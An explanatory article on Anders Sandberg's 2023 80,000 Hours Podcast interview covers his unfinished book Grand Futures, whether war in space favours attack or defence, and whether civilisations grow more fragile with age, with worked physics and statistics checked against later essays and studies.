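# Anders Sandberg on grand futures and war in space: 80,000 Hours Podcast #165 (2023)

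## The interview and the unfinished book behind it

On 6 October 2023 the 80,000 Hours Podcast released its 165th episode, an interview of two hours and 48 minutes with Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher then at the University of Oxford. The interviewer was Rob Wiblin, head of research at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to work on the world's most pressing problems. Wiblin took most of his questions from Sandberg's unfinished book, *Grand Futures*, which is about what a civilisation could do within the laws of physics if it survives. He mainly asked whether war in space would favour attack or defence, whether civilisations grow more fragile with age, and how good the future could be. They also discussed whether the universe is a simulation, UFO reports, a supposed room-temperature superconductor then in the news, and Sandberg's suspicion that some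 causes come after their effects (retrocausation).

Sandberg trained in computer science and neuroscience. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Stockholm University on neural network models of memory and came to Oxford in 2006, according to the CV in the University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg*. A year later he joined the Future of Humanity Institute, a small group in the philosophy faculty that studied human extinction and the long-term future. He already knew its founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, by email from transhumanist circles, whose members want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. He told that story in an earlier episode, *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), where he also said that he works on about ten projects at once, switches whenever one frustrates him, and is easily drawn to whichever problem looks most appealing.

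### *Grand Futures* since 2016

In November 2016 Sandberg gave a talk at a leadership school's meeting on the Dutch coast. The theme was "What's your vision?", and the participants were to think about theirs while walking along the beach in silence. Sandberg decided that his vision was a book that would bring together research from his many papers, and he sketched the chapters that afternoon. He thinks he wrote the first one the following year. Friends who saw the plan told him to cut the first third, which was about how to solve all the world's problems, and he did.

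The remaining two-thirds start with how rich and sustainable life on Earth could become, then cover settling the solar system, the galaxy and the space beyond it, and how much energy and computation the universe could provide. In a blog post from about a year into the work, *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, Sandberg gave the book two aims: to outline what is physically possible, and to explore what makes a future good. The first has taken up most of the pages. He told Wiblin that he leaves the meaning of "good" and "grand" until relatively late in the book.

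By the end of 2022 he was giving interviews about it. The Future of Life Institute's *Anders Sandberg on Grand Futures and the Limits of Physics* (2022) opens by asking whether it still makes sense to write long books. Hear This Idea's *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023), recorded in front of an audience in Cambridge, followed in April 2023. Sandberg said there that the core argument was finished and the manuscript stood at 1,400 pages. But he was "probably half done", because he still had to fill the gaps, check the facts, find a publisher and fight an editor over the footnotes. The page count was the same when he spoke to Wiblin, who admitted that he had not read the whole draft. Wiblin's text-to-speech software had estimated that it would take 33 hours to read aloud, even at a very fast pace.

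The well-studied topics were mostly what held the book up. Economists have written about post-scarcity societies, NASA has published many books on life support and space habitats, and the literature on sustainability is vast. Sandberg felt he had to review all of it before he could write a responsible chapter. When a field consists of only two papers, he can in effect write the third. He said that when the pile of books annoys him, he switches to a question like whether one could build a quantum barrier that no particle can cross. Wiblin pointed out that a lone pioneer is more likely to make a mistake that nobody notices. Sandberg tries to prevent this by using only textbook physics and pestering specialists. The chapters that came easily are therefore also the ones that most need outside checking. He said he already had helpers but no good workflow for taking in what they told him.

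He had tried GPT, OpenAI's language model, as one such helper. He asked it to finish a section on what counts as a breathable atmosphere, and it produced a batch of numbers without references. He didn't trust them, so he looked them up and got absorbed in the literature on minimum and maximum oxygen concentrations. He learned something but didn't write the paragraph any faster. He thought GPT did well at introductions and endings, where not every sentence has to be exactly true, and badly at text dense with facts, which is most of *Grand Futures*. Sandberg replied "That is the fear" when Wiblin suggested that GPT-6 might make an amazing research assistant in another year or two.

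GPT-6 models now exist, and Sandberg has kept up with the field. In *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race defines our future"), a Swedish essay from November 2026, he wrote that language models have gone from completing lines of code to carrying out whole programming projects, including tests. It is unclear whether he has tried the newer models on the manuscript. A model that gives correct oxygen figures would resolve his 2023 complaint, but someone would still have to decide what to include in and cut from a 1,400-page book.

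*Grand Futures* had apparently not been published by December 2026. One offshoot, a chapter on the lifespans of civilisations, appeared in another book before the interview, and Sandberg has continued to speak about the rest. The Foresight Institute's *Anders Sandberg* lists recordings of "The Path to Grand Futures" from 2024 and a 2026 talk on how fast one could build a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors around a star that captures most of its light. The Future of Humanity Institute has closed since the interview. Sandberg now works at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, according to Deep Dive's *What's Next for Humanity?*, the announcement of a bar lecture in Barcelona on 9 December 2026. The announcement mentions his research, his TEDx talk and his Oxford Union debate, but no book.

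Part of the delay came from a second book, *Surf's Up*, which Sandberg was writing in 2023 with Cyril Holm, a professor of jurisprudence at Stockholm University. He had got dragged into it, as he put it, because "I'm rather stupid". The book is about superintelligence, meaning minds far more capable than any human across nearly all tasks, and what would happen to law if people built such minds safely. People already leave much of their thinking to courts and markets, which settle questions too large for one person. If software can do that work better, it might replace large parts of society, with results that people might not want. Sandberg has since presented this argument in a 2025 talk, "AI & Leviathan", and in *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, where he treats institutions from queues to markets as extensions of human cognition and asks what follows if AI can extend it too. It is not clear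 from the talks whether the book is finished.

### Exploratory engineering and the dust grain

Sandberg calls his method exploratory engineering. He works out what known physics permits, without claiming that anyone will build it or yet knows how. An ordinary engineer starts with a budget and the available materials. Sandberg told Hear This Idea that an exploratory engineer instead asks what materials could exist, uses only well-understood physics, adds a safety factor wherever there is doubt, and ignores the cost. The design has to work, but it doesn't matter if later engineers laugh at it.

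Sandberg's favourite precedent is a moon rocket study by the British Interplanetary Society. In the late 1930s, members of the society worked out how to send a person to the moon and back, based on the rocketry of their day. They assumed solid fuel, and their design looked little like Apollo. After the war they revised the study using lessons from the V-2, the German liquid-fuelled missile. The engineer Eric Drexler did something similar for nanotechnology when he designed molecular machinery out of diamond. He chose diamond because he could calculate how it behaves, and left open whether anyone would use it.

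Both of those are arguments that something can be done, which need only one workable design. An argument that something can't be done has to rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of, so it needs a limit that applies to all of them. For example, when Wiblin asked in the interview what would most hinder machines or living things from spreading across the galaxy, Sandberg said dust. A probe moving at a large fraction of the speed of light would hit a grain floating in space at that same speed. Could a hard enough shield stop the grain?

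Take a probe at a tenth of light speed. The energy of motion of each nucleon in the grain (each proton or neutron, with a rest energy of about 939 million electronvolts) is

$$E = (\gamma - 1)\,mc^2 \approx 0.005 \times 939\ \text{MeV} \approx 4.7\ \text{MeV},$$

where $\gamma$ is the relativistic factor, about 1.005 at this speed. On the other side of the comparison stands whatever holds the shield together. The strongest chemical bond, between carbon and oxygen in carbon monoxide, takes about 11 electronvolts to break, and carbon monoxide is useless as armour because it doesn't link up into anything larger. Diamond, Sandberg said, is about as good as a solid gets. So every nucleon in the grain arrives with some 400,000 times the energy of the best bond in its way. The grain stops behaving like a bullet and acts more like a particle beam, and a one-gram pebble would release as much energy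 as about a hundred tonnes of TNT.

Better chemistry can't change this, because chemists can rearrange bonds but can't make them hundreds of thousands of times stronger. Sandberg also considered more exotic matter. Atoms may link into far stronger chains in the magnetic fields at the surface of a neutron star, though physicists disagree about whether they do. The very dense forms of matter all seem to need enormous pressure to hold together.

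The calculation rules out only shields that rely on the strength of their material. A single carbon atom already carries 11 electronvolts at about 13 kilometres per second, and Voyager 1 is travelling faster than that and is still intact. A thick shield can work even as it loses material. The calculation therefore doesn't set a top speed for starships, which depends on how much shielding a probe can carry, how many probes are sent in the hope that some get through, and how much gravel there is between the stars. Astronomers can see fine dust because it has a lot of surface for its mass and blocks starlight. Larger grains are much harder to observe, and nobody knows how many there are. A probe could also travel slowly, but its machinery would have to keep working for a very long time without spare parts. Engineers have little practice at that because on Earth it is usually cheaper to buy a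 replacement.

Sandberg's conclusions depend on the physics he assumes. He has a long chapter on ways in which current physics could be wrong, and finds that some errors would matter much more than others. A small correction to general relativity would barely change what he says about black holes. A mistake about the minimum energy needed to erase information would matter far more, since much of what he says about computation depends on it. His earlier work has already been challenged in this area. In 2017 he, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed that we see no sign of alien civilisations because they are asleep, waiting for a colder universe in which each unit of energy allows more computation. In April 2019 Wiblin and Harris added a note to their page saying that a new paper strongly disputed the idea and traced it to a misunderstanding of the physics of computation. Exploratory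 engineering makes such assumptions easier for critics to find, but it doesn't prevent this sort of error.

### Why bother now?

A listener had sent Wiblin an objection: isn't this mostly a fun exercise, relevant perhaps to people in a million years' time?

Sandberg's first answer was hope. He has spent much of his career on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, and journalists like to ask him how he sleeps. He says he sleeps well because he is an optimist, and that one has to be optimistic about the future to want to save it. He had said on the podcast Hear This Idea that he and his colleagues thought humanity had something like a 90 per cent chance of making it, but that they spent their days on the chance that it wouldn't, and nobody was writing about the futures in which it did.

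This is believable as a motive, but it is less clear that it needs 1,400 pages of physics. One of the Cambridge interviewers asked Sandberg whether anything would change for people today if a Dyson sphere could support ten times as many people as he had calculated, or a tenth as many, and he more or less conceded that nothing would. Most people would be fine with hearing that the future holds 10^90 people rather than 10^100. Hope only requires that the future could be very large. People can also want to prevent extinction for the sake of those already alive, without any view about galaxies.

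His second answer was that some resources are running out. Nearly all deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen useful as fusion fuel, dates from the Big Bang, and it is gradually being used up. The expansion of the universe is carrying other galaxy clusters away, and in a few hundred billion years nobody will be able to reach them. Sandberg cheerfully admitted that this is too slow to be urgent. He wants the survey done in case other resources are running out faster, which is reasonable, but he has not yet shown that any are.

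The third answer has more force because it sets a deadline, which is when people leave. Sandberg pointed out in 2018 that a signal can travel between any two humans within about a seventh of a second. Once people have spread between galaxies, one side might learn a billion years late what the other had promised to some aliens, and by then it may have promised something else. People would have to settle shared rules, or a contract to wake a sleeper in a trillion years, while they can still talk to each other. How urgent that is depends on when anyone leaves, and on whether an agreement made beforehand would still bind descendants who can no longer be reached.

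## Whether war in space would favour attack or defence

Descendants who live too far apart to keep an agreement might still live close enough to shoot at each other. Whether they do depends partly on whether an attack would succeed. A conflict is defence-dominant when defending takes far fewer resources than attacking successfully, and Sandberg thinks much of space is like that. Wiblin raised the opposite view, which he remembered from an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern.

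### The case for striking first

Gwern's *Colder Wars* starts with the early Cold War, when some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built up a nuclear arsenal. A first strike was tempting because missiles could come from anywhere, a single hit was devastating, nothing could stop them, and nobody could see them early enough to respond. Gwern thinks space is worse on every count. An attacker could steer a comet out of the target's own Kuiper Belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, or launch a relativistic projectile, which travels at a large fraction of the speed of light and destroys by impact alone. He argues that blowing up a billion tons of ice headed for New York at half the speed of light would be useless, because all of the ice would still arrive.

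Retaliation deters an attack only if the victim can tell who was responsible. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb to the country that made it from the isotopes in its fallout. A comet from the victim's own system carries no such evidence, and an attacker could even steal one from a second system to throw at a third. Gwern therefore expects everyone to strike first.

The ice example only holds if the bomb goes off late. If it goes off a light year out, the ice still has two years to travel, and fragments that drift sideways at a little over ten centimetres a second would miss the Earth. Gwern also accepts that a planet with good telescopes and a massive laser would beat any plausible fleet of warships. He replies that an asteroid could carry lasers too, dug into the rock, which would only have to keep the defenders busy until impact. He admits that it is unclear who would win, then assumes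 the attacker would because he isn't optimistic. The case for striking first is much weaker without that assumption.

Sandberg told Wiblin that some authors had used this worry to argue that people must stay on one planet forever. He didn't name them, but one may be Émile Torres, who made the argument, writing as Phil Torres, in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). Torres expects settlers to evolve, and to modify themselves, into species that can't understand or trust each other. Each would arm to protect itself, and its neighbours would mistake this for preparation to attack and arm too. On Earth a state can step in, but a message takes 20 years to reach even a nearby star like Gliese 581, which is too slow for police to keep order. Torres also thinks deterrence would fail, partly for Gwern's reason: with billions of species, nobody could tell who had fired.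 *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes the conclusion of the journal article behind the essay, that "the longer the delay, the better".

Torres drew on Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University and the author of *Dark Skies* (2020), who wants people to do without space colonies for at least several centuries. In Open Forum's *Planet wars*, Deudney warned that whoever can steer an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer one towards it. He would leave asteroid deflection to a consortium of leading states. After the article was written, NASA shifted a small asteroid's orbit by crashing its DART spacecraft into it in September 2022. But using an asteroid as a weapon would take much finer steering than NASA has demonstrated, because an attacker has to hit one country and spare another, while a defender only needs the asteroid to miss the Earth.

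Neither author actually says "forever". Both accept that humanity has to leave the Earth in the very long run.

Milan Ćirković, who had worked with Sandberg on the sleeping-aliens idea, answered Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He thought the defenders of a planetary system would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supplies and the ability to concentrate their forces. He also thought attackers would gain little from plunder, since desperate defenders could destroy whatever they had come for, while billions of other stars stood undefended. He added that if planets are as easy to destroy as Torres believes, staying at home would leave humanity at the mercy of any hostile aliens. His last argument is good if there are aliens, but Torres had assumed there weren't.

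### Sandberg's answer by distance

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg said that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others. He considered Earth orbit dangerous because everything is close together and moving fast, and debris can do as much harm as missiles. But Townsend (2020) argued in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* that military planners wrongly believe orbit favours attackers, and that this belief drives an arms race. Sandberg said defenders do better between planets, since a missile takes months to reach Mars and its target can move in the meantime. He was unsure about war between stars, because a civilisation that gets better at crossing those distances also gets better at attacking across them. He expected peace at the largest distances, because cosmic expansion would prevent one side from even telling its own distant members that it had declared war.

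All of this depends on the defender moving. An attacker can calculate where a planet will be when a projectile arrives, but a space habitat makes small course corrections, and Sandberg said that being 100 metres from the expected spot might be enough for an asteroid to miss it. He tested the idea against the most powerful weapon he could think of, a Dyson sphere covered in lasers that together focus the whole output of a star. He said it could boil off planets many light years away but could not hit people who were moving at random.

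He gave Wiblin no figures, but the claim is easy to check for a Sun-like star 10 light years from its target. An array of lasers about 20 kilometres across could focus its light on an area the size of the Earth. The energy that holds the Earth together by gravity is about $2.2\times10^{32}$ joules, so the time needed to supply it is

$$t = \frac{2.2\times10^{32}\ \text{J}}{3.8\times10^{26}\ \text{W}} \approx 6\times10^{5}\ \text{s},$$

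or about a week. The surface would become uninhabitable long before that.

Now aim at a habitat instead. The attacker sees it where it was 10 years ago, and the beam takes another 10 years to get there. If the habitat changed its speed by one kilometre per second just after the light left it, then, ignoring the gravity of its star, it could be anywhere within

$$r = 1\ \text{km/s} \times 20\ \text{years} \approx 6.3\times10^{8}\ \text{km},$$

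which is about 4 AU, or four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. To be sure of hitting it, the attacker has to spread the beam over a disc of that radius. This leaves about 300 watts per square metre, less than a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

So Sandberg is right, but much depends on how fast the habitat moves. The intensity is inversely proportional to the square of the habitat's speed. At 100 metres per second, a habitat would face about 30 kilowatts per square metre, more than twenty times normal sunlight, and might well overheat. A hundred stars firing together would produce the same intensity on a habitat moving at 1 kilometre per second. The stationkeeping needed to avoid a single rock would be far too little to protect a habitat from a star.

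Sandberg drew a more general rule from such cases, that the less an attacker knows about a target, the more destructive energy they need. Someone who knows exactly where you are can fire a laser at your heart. Someone with a rougher idea needs a machine gun, and someone who knows even less has to blow up the neighbourhood. An attacker who also knows what you think and believe can win you over with a nice letter. Sandberg therefore worries more about computer viruses and very clever memes than about explosions.

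Ćirković wrote in 2018 that harmful ideas would spread more easily by radio than by fleet, and he expected immunity to them to improve as well. Distance offers little protection against such ideas, since a message takes almost no resources to send and still works when it arrives late. The receiver can refuse to run code from strangers, but an argument is harder to refuse because the receiver has to understand it before deciding to ignore it.

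### Would the target see it coming?

One reader of the interview objected online that defenders can only dodge what they see, and a weapon that travels at nearly the speed of light arrives almost together with the light that would reveal it. For lasers this is simply true. For projectiles it depends on the distance. A projectile at speed $v$ takes $d/v$ to cover a distance $d$, while the light from its launch takes $d/c$. The warning is the difference:

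$$t_{\text{warning}} = \frac{d}{c}\left(\frac{c}{v}-1\right).$$

The same formula works if the defender first spots the projectile later in its flight, with $d$ as the distance at that point.

| Distance when spotted | Warning at 0.9c | Warning at 0.99c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 light hour | 7 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 10 light years | 1.1 years | 37 days |
| 2.5 million light years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

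Thirty-seven days of warning gives a habitat plenty of time but doesn't help a planet that can't shoot back. The longer warning times also assume that someone notices the launch, which might be hard. A one-tonne projectile at 0.99c carries about as much energy as humanity uses in a year. A Sun-like star emits that much in under two microseconds, so the launch could easily go unnoticed among the other activities of a civilisation that runs on starlight. The objection is therefore fair for neighbouring stars, unless the defenders have sensors far out along the route.

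### War between galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (November 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which is 2.5 million light years away. Each side uses the energy of its whole galaxy and has every technology that can be invented. Wiblin liked the essay enough to devote an episode to it in 2026.

Millidge considers lasers, relativistic projectiles and invasion fleets. Lasers arrive without warning, but they are aimed using information that is 5 million years out of date by the time they hit. Projectiles are slower, but can carry sensors and small engines to home in on a moving target. Defenders can make them miss without destroying them, by blinding their sensors and pushing them further off course than they can correct. The lasers needed for this are ones the defenders would probably own anyway.

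Fleets do worst because they have to stop. A braking rocket points its exhaust at the enemy, and Millidge expects the burn to last for thousands of years. Wiblin underestimated the difficulty of stopping when he said it takes about as much equipment again as speeding up. If a rocket has to start at ten times its final mass to reach cruising speed, it has to start at a hundred times to be able to stop as well. An attacker could use lasers at home to accelerate the fleet, but would have none at the destination to slow it down.

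A few of the numbers are wrong. Millidge says the attackers' lasers, with a combined power of $10^{35}$ watts, would vaporise the Earth in 10 microseconds, which Wiblin repeats as "a few microseconds". Vaporising the Earth takes about $10^{32}$ joules, so at that power it would take about a millisecond. The error may be in the power, since 10 microseconds would be about right for $10^{37}$ watts, roughly what all the stars in the Milky Way emit. Millidge and Wiblin also both give 250,000 years of warning for a projectile at 0.9c, instead of 278,000.

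The mistake about focusing is much larger. Millidge wants to use laser apertures thousands of kilometres across to hit a spot a few hundred kilometres wide in the other galaxy. Light spreads as it travels, and the radius of the spot is about $1.22\,\lambda L/D$ for wavelength $\lambda$, distance $L$ and aperture $D$. With light of one micrometre, an aperture of 5,000 kilometres gives a spot about 6 million kilometres in radius. Reducing the radius to 300 kilometres requires an aperture of about 0.6 AU, or half that with visible light. This roughly agrees with Millidge's own figure for telescopes, which is 100 AU to make out a single kilometre in Andromeda.

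*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous list of nine objections, identifies this error but then calls for an aperture thousands of times too large. Correcting the error changes less than one might expect. A civilisation that has surrounded its stars with collectors could build an aperture 0.6 AU wide, and even the blurred beam, at $10^{35}$ watts, would deliver enough energy to destroy the Earth in about half an hour. A habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second could, after 5 million years, be anywhere within 17 light years of where it would otherwise have been. Spread over a disc that size, the same beam would deliver only about one watt per square metre.

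The critic also doubts that deflecting projectiles takes little energy, and estimates about $10^{20}$ joules for a million-tonne projectile seen a light hour away at 0.9c. This assumes the defender can push for the whole flight time of 4,000 seconds, but light from the projectile takes 3,600 seconds to reach the defender, which leaves only 400. The push then has to be at least ten times as strong. But the attacker used about $10^{26}$ joules for the launch, so defence still takes tens of thousands of times less energy. The main conclusion still holds, at least for defenders who have prepared.

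Preparing for war is burdensome in other ways. Millidge recommends that civilisations draw the hydrogen out of their stars, share it among billions of habitats on irregular orbits, and treat anything fixed in place as expendable. They would also need sensors far outside the galaxy, clouds of dust along the likely approaches, hidden factories, the means to strike back, and a way to find any self-replicating probe that slips through. But fast thinking requires densely packed computers, which are targets. Because lasers give no warning, a civilisation has to spread out before any attack and accept slower minds for as long as it has neighbours it doesn't trust.

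Millidge finds attack and defence much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, with only a small advantage to the defender. At that distance the attacker aims using information that is only years old, and the defender has less time to react. This fits Sandberg's uncertainty about war at this scale, which is also where Torres expects most of the fighting.

### Massed attacks, concealment and vacuum decay

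Listeners asked about a much larger attacker. A civilisation with a billion years' head start could send more projectiles than the defenders could track, and the defenders would probably run out of tracking capacity before they ran out of energy. Millidge assumed two sides of similar strength, so his essay doesn't settle this. The critic calls his result circular for that reason. That seems too harsh, because defending takes far fewer resources than attacking, so a defender can be considerably weaker and still hold out. Still, there must be some ratio of strength at which the defence fails.

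Others asked about concealment, since an attacker could keep projectiles cold and dark and radiate their heat away from the target. Millidge had anticipated this objection, arguing that almost nothing natural moves that fast between galaxies and that gas and dust around the defenders' galaxy would reveal a projectile. He expects the defenders to win this contest but doesn't guarantee it, and nobody has worked it out in enough detail to be more certain.

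Vacuum decay would be harder to defend against. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough event could create a bubble of the lower state, which would grow at practically the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. No one would see it coming, and there is no known defence. Torres suggested that a suicidal cult might trigger the decay on purpose. Physicists still haven't established that space is unstable in this way, and Ćirković called it irresponsible to write as if they had.

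Sandberg told Wiblin that even this would be "only a local problem", since the expansion of the universe carries distant regions away faster than the bubble can follow. But a bubble that started today could still eventually reach galaxies that are now some 16 billion light years away.

The forum writer JordanStone (2025) thinks such dangers should make people wary of settling other stars at all. He or she argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that with enough independent civilisations, one will eventually set off something that ends the galaxy. If each of $N$ settled systems has a chance $p$ per century of doing so, the chance that none does is about $e^{-pN}$. With 100 billion systems and a chance of one in 100 billion each, the galaxy has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century.

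One reply was that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light would keep some people safe. Without cosmic expansion this fails, because the bubble is faster than any probe and eventually catches up. A better reply is that the systems may not be independent. In a later post JordanStone suggests that they might all run similar AIs or come to agree on what matters, and puts the chance that such galaxy-ending risks are real at anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day". JordanStone still expects physics to favour defence in ordinary war. Both views can be true, because a weapon that kills its user is useless for conquest, even though a single user could still end the galaxy.

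### Who would be there to fight?

Torres fears war with our own descendants, but we might also meet aliens. In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues proposed that some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they expand quickly and prevent new ones from arising where they have settled. This would explain why humans appeared so early in a universe whose smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, since little room would be left for civilisations to arise later. Using a model based on only one date, that of our own appearance, they estimate that grabby civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The two sides would meet where both had only just settled the galaxies and neither had yet built the defences Millidge describes. Millidge does expect short wars over galaxies that two colonisers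 reach at about the same time.

All these arguments imply that humanity is, for now, an easy target. Wiblin and Millidge take some comfort from the fact that nobody has hit Earth, although life here has been visible from other galaxies for hundreds of millions of years. This is rather weak evidence against aliens who destroy any living planet they see, because if they had hit Earth, we wouldn't be here to consider the question. It is almost no evidence against aliens who only object to competitors. Observers in Andromeda see Earth as it was 2.5 million years ago, before there were modern humans. Heavy industry is about 200 years old, so attackers waiting for signs of it could have hit Earth by now only if they were within about 100 light years.

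## Whether civilisations grow more fragile with age

A civilisation can collapse without being attacked. Sandberg started to worry about this while working out how to move galaxies, a project that might take a billion years. He told 80,000 Hours that society might limit the project more than physics would, since it would need a team throughout and most organisations don't last long. He read historians' general explanations of why civilisations rise and fall, and found them compelling but contradictory. So he collected data on how long civilisations had lasted and fitted curves to it.

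### How to tell ageing from bad luck

The hazard rate is the chance that something still standing ends in the next unit of time. For people it climbs steeply in later life. If it stays at a constant value $\lambda$, the share that survives to age $t$ is

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t},$$

so half are gone after a half-life of $\ln 2/\lambda$, and the average lifespan is $1/\lambda$. At 0.35 per cent a year, for example, the half-life is 198 years. A state that has already stood for a thousand years then has the same even chance of lasting another 198 as a state founded yesterday.

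In a blog post from 2017, *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Sandberg also considered risks that grow or shrink as a power of time. These give a Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\tau)^k}.$$

Here $\tau$ sets the timescale and $k$ the shape. The hazard rate is constant if $k = 1$. It rises with age if $k > 1$, which is the definition of ageing, and falls with age if $k < 1$, so the young are most at risk.

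In 2011, the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman studied the lifespans of 41 ancient empires, which averaged 220 years. He found that they fitted a constant hazard rate well, meaning that an empire's risk of ending did not depend on its age. Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints his data. Eighteen of the empires (44 per cent) ended within a century, eight of the remaining 23 (35 per cent) ended in their second century, and six of the remaining 15 (40 per cent) ended in their third. Human death rates, by contrast, rise steeply in old age.

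The first century doesn't fit a constant rate, though. About eight of the 41 empires should have ended within 50 years, but only two did, and 16 ended in the next 50. This is probably partly because the table dates each empire from its "adulthood". Rome's entry starts at the year 0, centuries after it began conquering its neighbours, and an empire that fell apart before adulthood wouldn't be in the table.

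### Sandberg's case for bad luck

Sandberg's chapter, "The lifespan of civilizations", came out in 2023 in *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection about past collapses and what they might mean for today. Sivadas writes in *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats* that Sandberg's book draft extends Arbesman's analysis to several other datasets and gets the same result. Sandberg told Wiblin that a constant hazard rate was the best fit he could find for civilisations, and that it also seemed to fit European kingdoms and other states. If decadence or environmental damage built up over time, older civilisations should fall more often, and he didn't see that. He therefore thinks civilisations probably collapse through bad luck.

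Sandberg didn't see a higher risk of collapse in young civilisations either, but warned that people may not count something as a civilisation if it collapsed immediately. He left open what causes these chance collapses. A collapse could require several unlikely events at once, or every civilisation could have a built-in weakness that doesn't get worse with age.

Sandberg says companies behave similarly. Their hazard rate is high in the start-up phase and then fairly constant, except that the very oldest firms are unusually safe. These tend to be breweries, or Japanese inns at hot springs, which sell something people always want. *The mortality of companies* (2015) cites work on Italian, Spanish and French firms whose lifespans are close to exponential, which fits a roughly constant hazard rate. It also describes two plausible economic theories of why older firms might be more likely to fail.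 In one, firms slow down as they accumulate rules and stale business relationships. In the other, they adapt so well to one market that they can't cope when it changes.

Rules accumulate, but only up to a point. Oxford's rulebook is 10 centimetres thick, and Sandberg wondered why it wasn't a metre thick after 800 years. A study of a century of regulations at Stanford found that growth eventually levels off, because administrators compress old rules while adding new ones. This counters one common explanation for why institutions decay, which is that their rules keep piling up. It doesn't show whether a university's chance of closing stays constant, since even a short set of rules could cause it to close.

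Cities seem even better at renewing themselves. People have lived in Jericho since not long after the Ice Age, and people still maintain Venice at great expense, although its lagoon had stopped being a useful defence by Napoleon's time. Both cities have outlived many of the states that ruled them, so how long a society lasts depends a lot on what one counts as a society.

### Two centuries of rising risk

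The best evidence against Sandberg came out six weeks after the episode. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues studied premodern states using survival analysis, which estimates how risk changes with age. They found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern was the same in both of their datasets, one of 324 states from between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE and the other of 291 polities from Seshat, a database built by archaeologists.

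Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) mentions familiar immediate causes of collapse, including conquest, coups, earthquakes and droughts. The researchers suggest that older states are worse at absorbing such shocks. As Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) explains, a system that is losing resilience usually takes longer to recover from each disturbance. The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States had crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery was slower than the one before. This pattern fits the idea, but it comes from only four crises in one region.

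Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible reasons why states grow more fragile with age, but don't test which of them matter. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* builds one such mechanism into a simulation, in which agrarian states collapse when their elites outnumber the positions available to them. This takes about 500 years for states that start with a low population, but about 200 for those that form after a collapse, because they start with more people. Only 30 per cent of the simulated states end this way, and neighbours annex the rest.

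### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an end. The 324 states come from a database that Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors, describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). In it, each new Chinese dynasty is a new state, and the Roman Empire is a separate state from the Republic. Kemp left out civilisations because their beginnings and ends are too hard to date. Perhaps governments grow more fragile with age but civilisations don't. Chinese civilisation, for example, has lasted through many dynasties.

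But this can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers counted empires and still found no ageing. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) covers 168 empires and treats every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. They lasted 298 years on average, and their median of 210 is close to the 207 expected from a constant hazard rate with that average. Ciliberti's formal test found no significant misfit either, but he estimated the average from the same data, which makes the test too lenient. He also found that empires that lasted more than three centuries tended to shrink over the last fifth of their lives, while shorter-lived ones stayed at full size until the end, which sounds more like ageing than his survival curve does.

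Kemp's database also leaves out states that died with their founders, because it includes only states whose institutions can work without relying on the ruler's charisma. This makes sense as a definition, but it makes young states look safer than they were. The bias should mostly affect the first few decades. Scheffer and colleagues found that risk kept rising for two centuries, so the bias probably explains only part of their result.

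The same gap appears in a study that supports Sandberg. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, took 87 civilisations from a list that Kemp had published in 2019 and fitted a constant risk of 0.35 per cent a year. He gives the half-life as 82 years, but at that rate it should be 198. His fitted curve also starts at about 107 civilisations, 20 more than he had, and takes 58 years to fall to 87. The data therefore look as if almost no civilisation collapsed in its first half century and the risk was constant after that.

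Harper (2024), in *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, then used the same 87 civilisations to argue the opposite, that they rarely fall until late in life and have a half-life of about 840 years. This can't be right, because according to a formula in the same chapter, fitted to the lifespans ranked by length, only about six of the 87 lasted that long. The earlier study is more believable, although Kemp has since called his 2019 list incomplete.

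There is a deeper problem with concluding from a constant hazard rate that nothing ages. Suppose there are 100 fragile societies and 100 sturdy ones, and that all of them become more likely to collapse as they get older:

| Century | Fragile societies that end | Sturdy societies that end | All societies that end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Second | 60% | 15% | 31% |
| Third | 70% | 20% | 30% |

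Each percentage is calculated from the societies that still exist when the century begins. The overall rate is almost flat even though every society is ageing, because the fragile ones end first and leave a sturdier group behind. Demographers face the same problem when they study people, and *Frailty or resilience?* discusses it for the inhabitants of medieval London.

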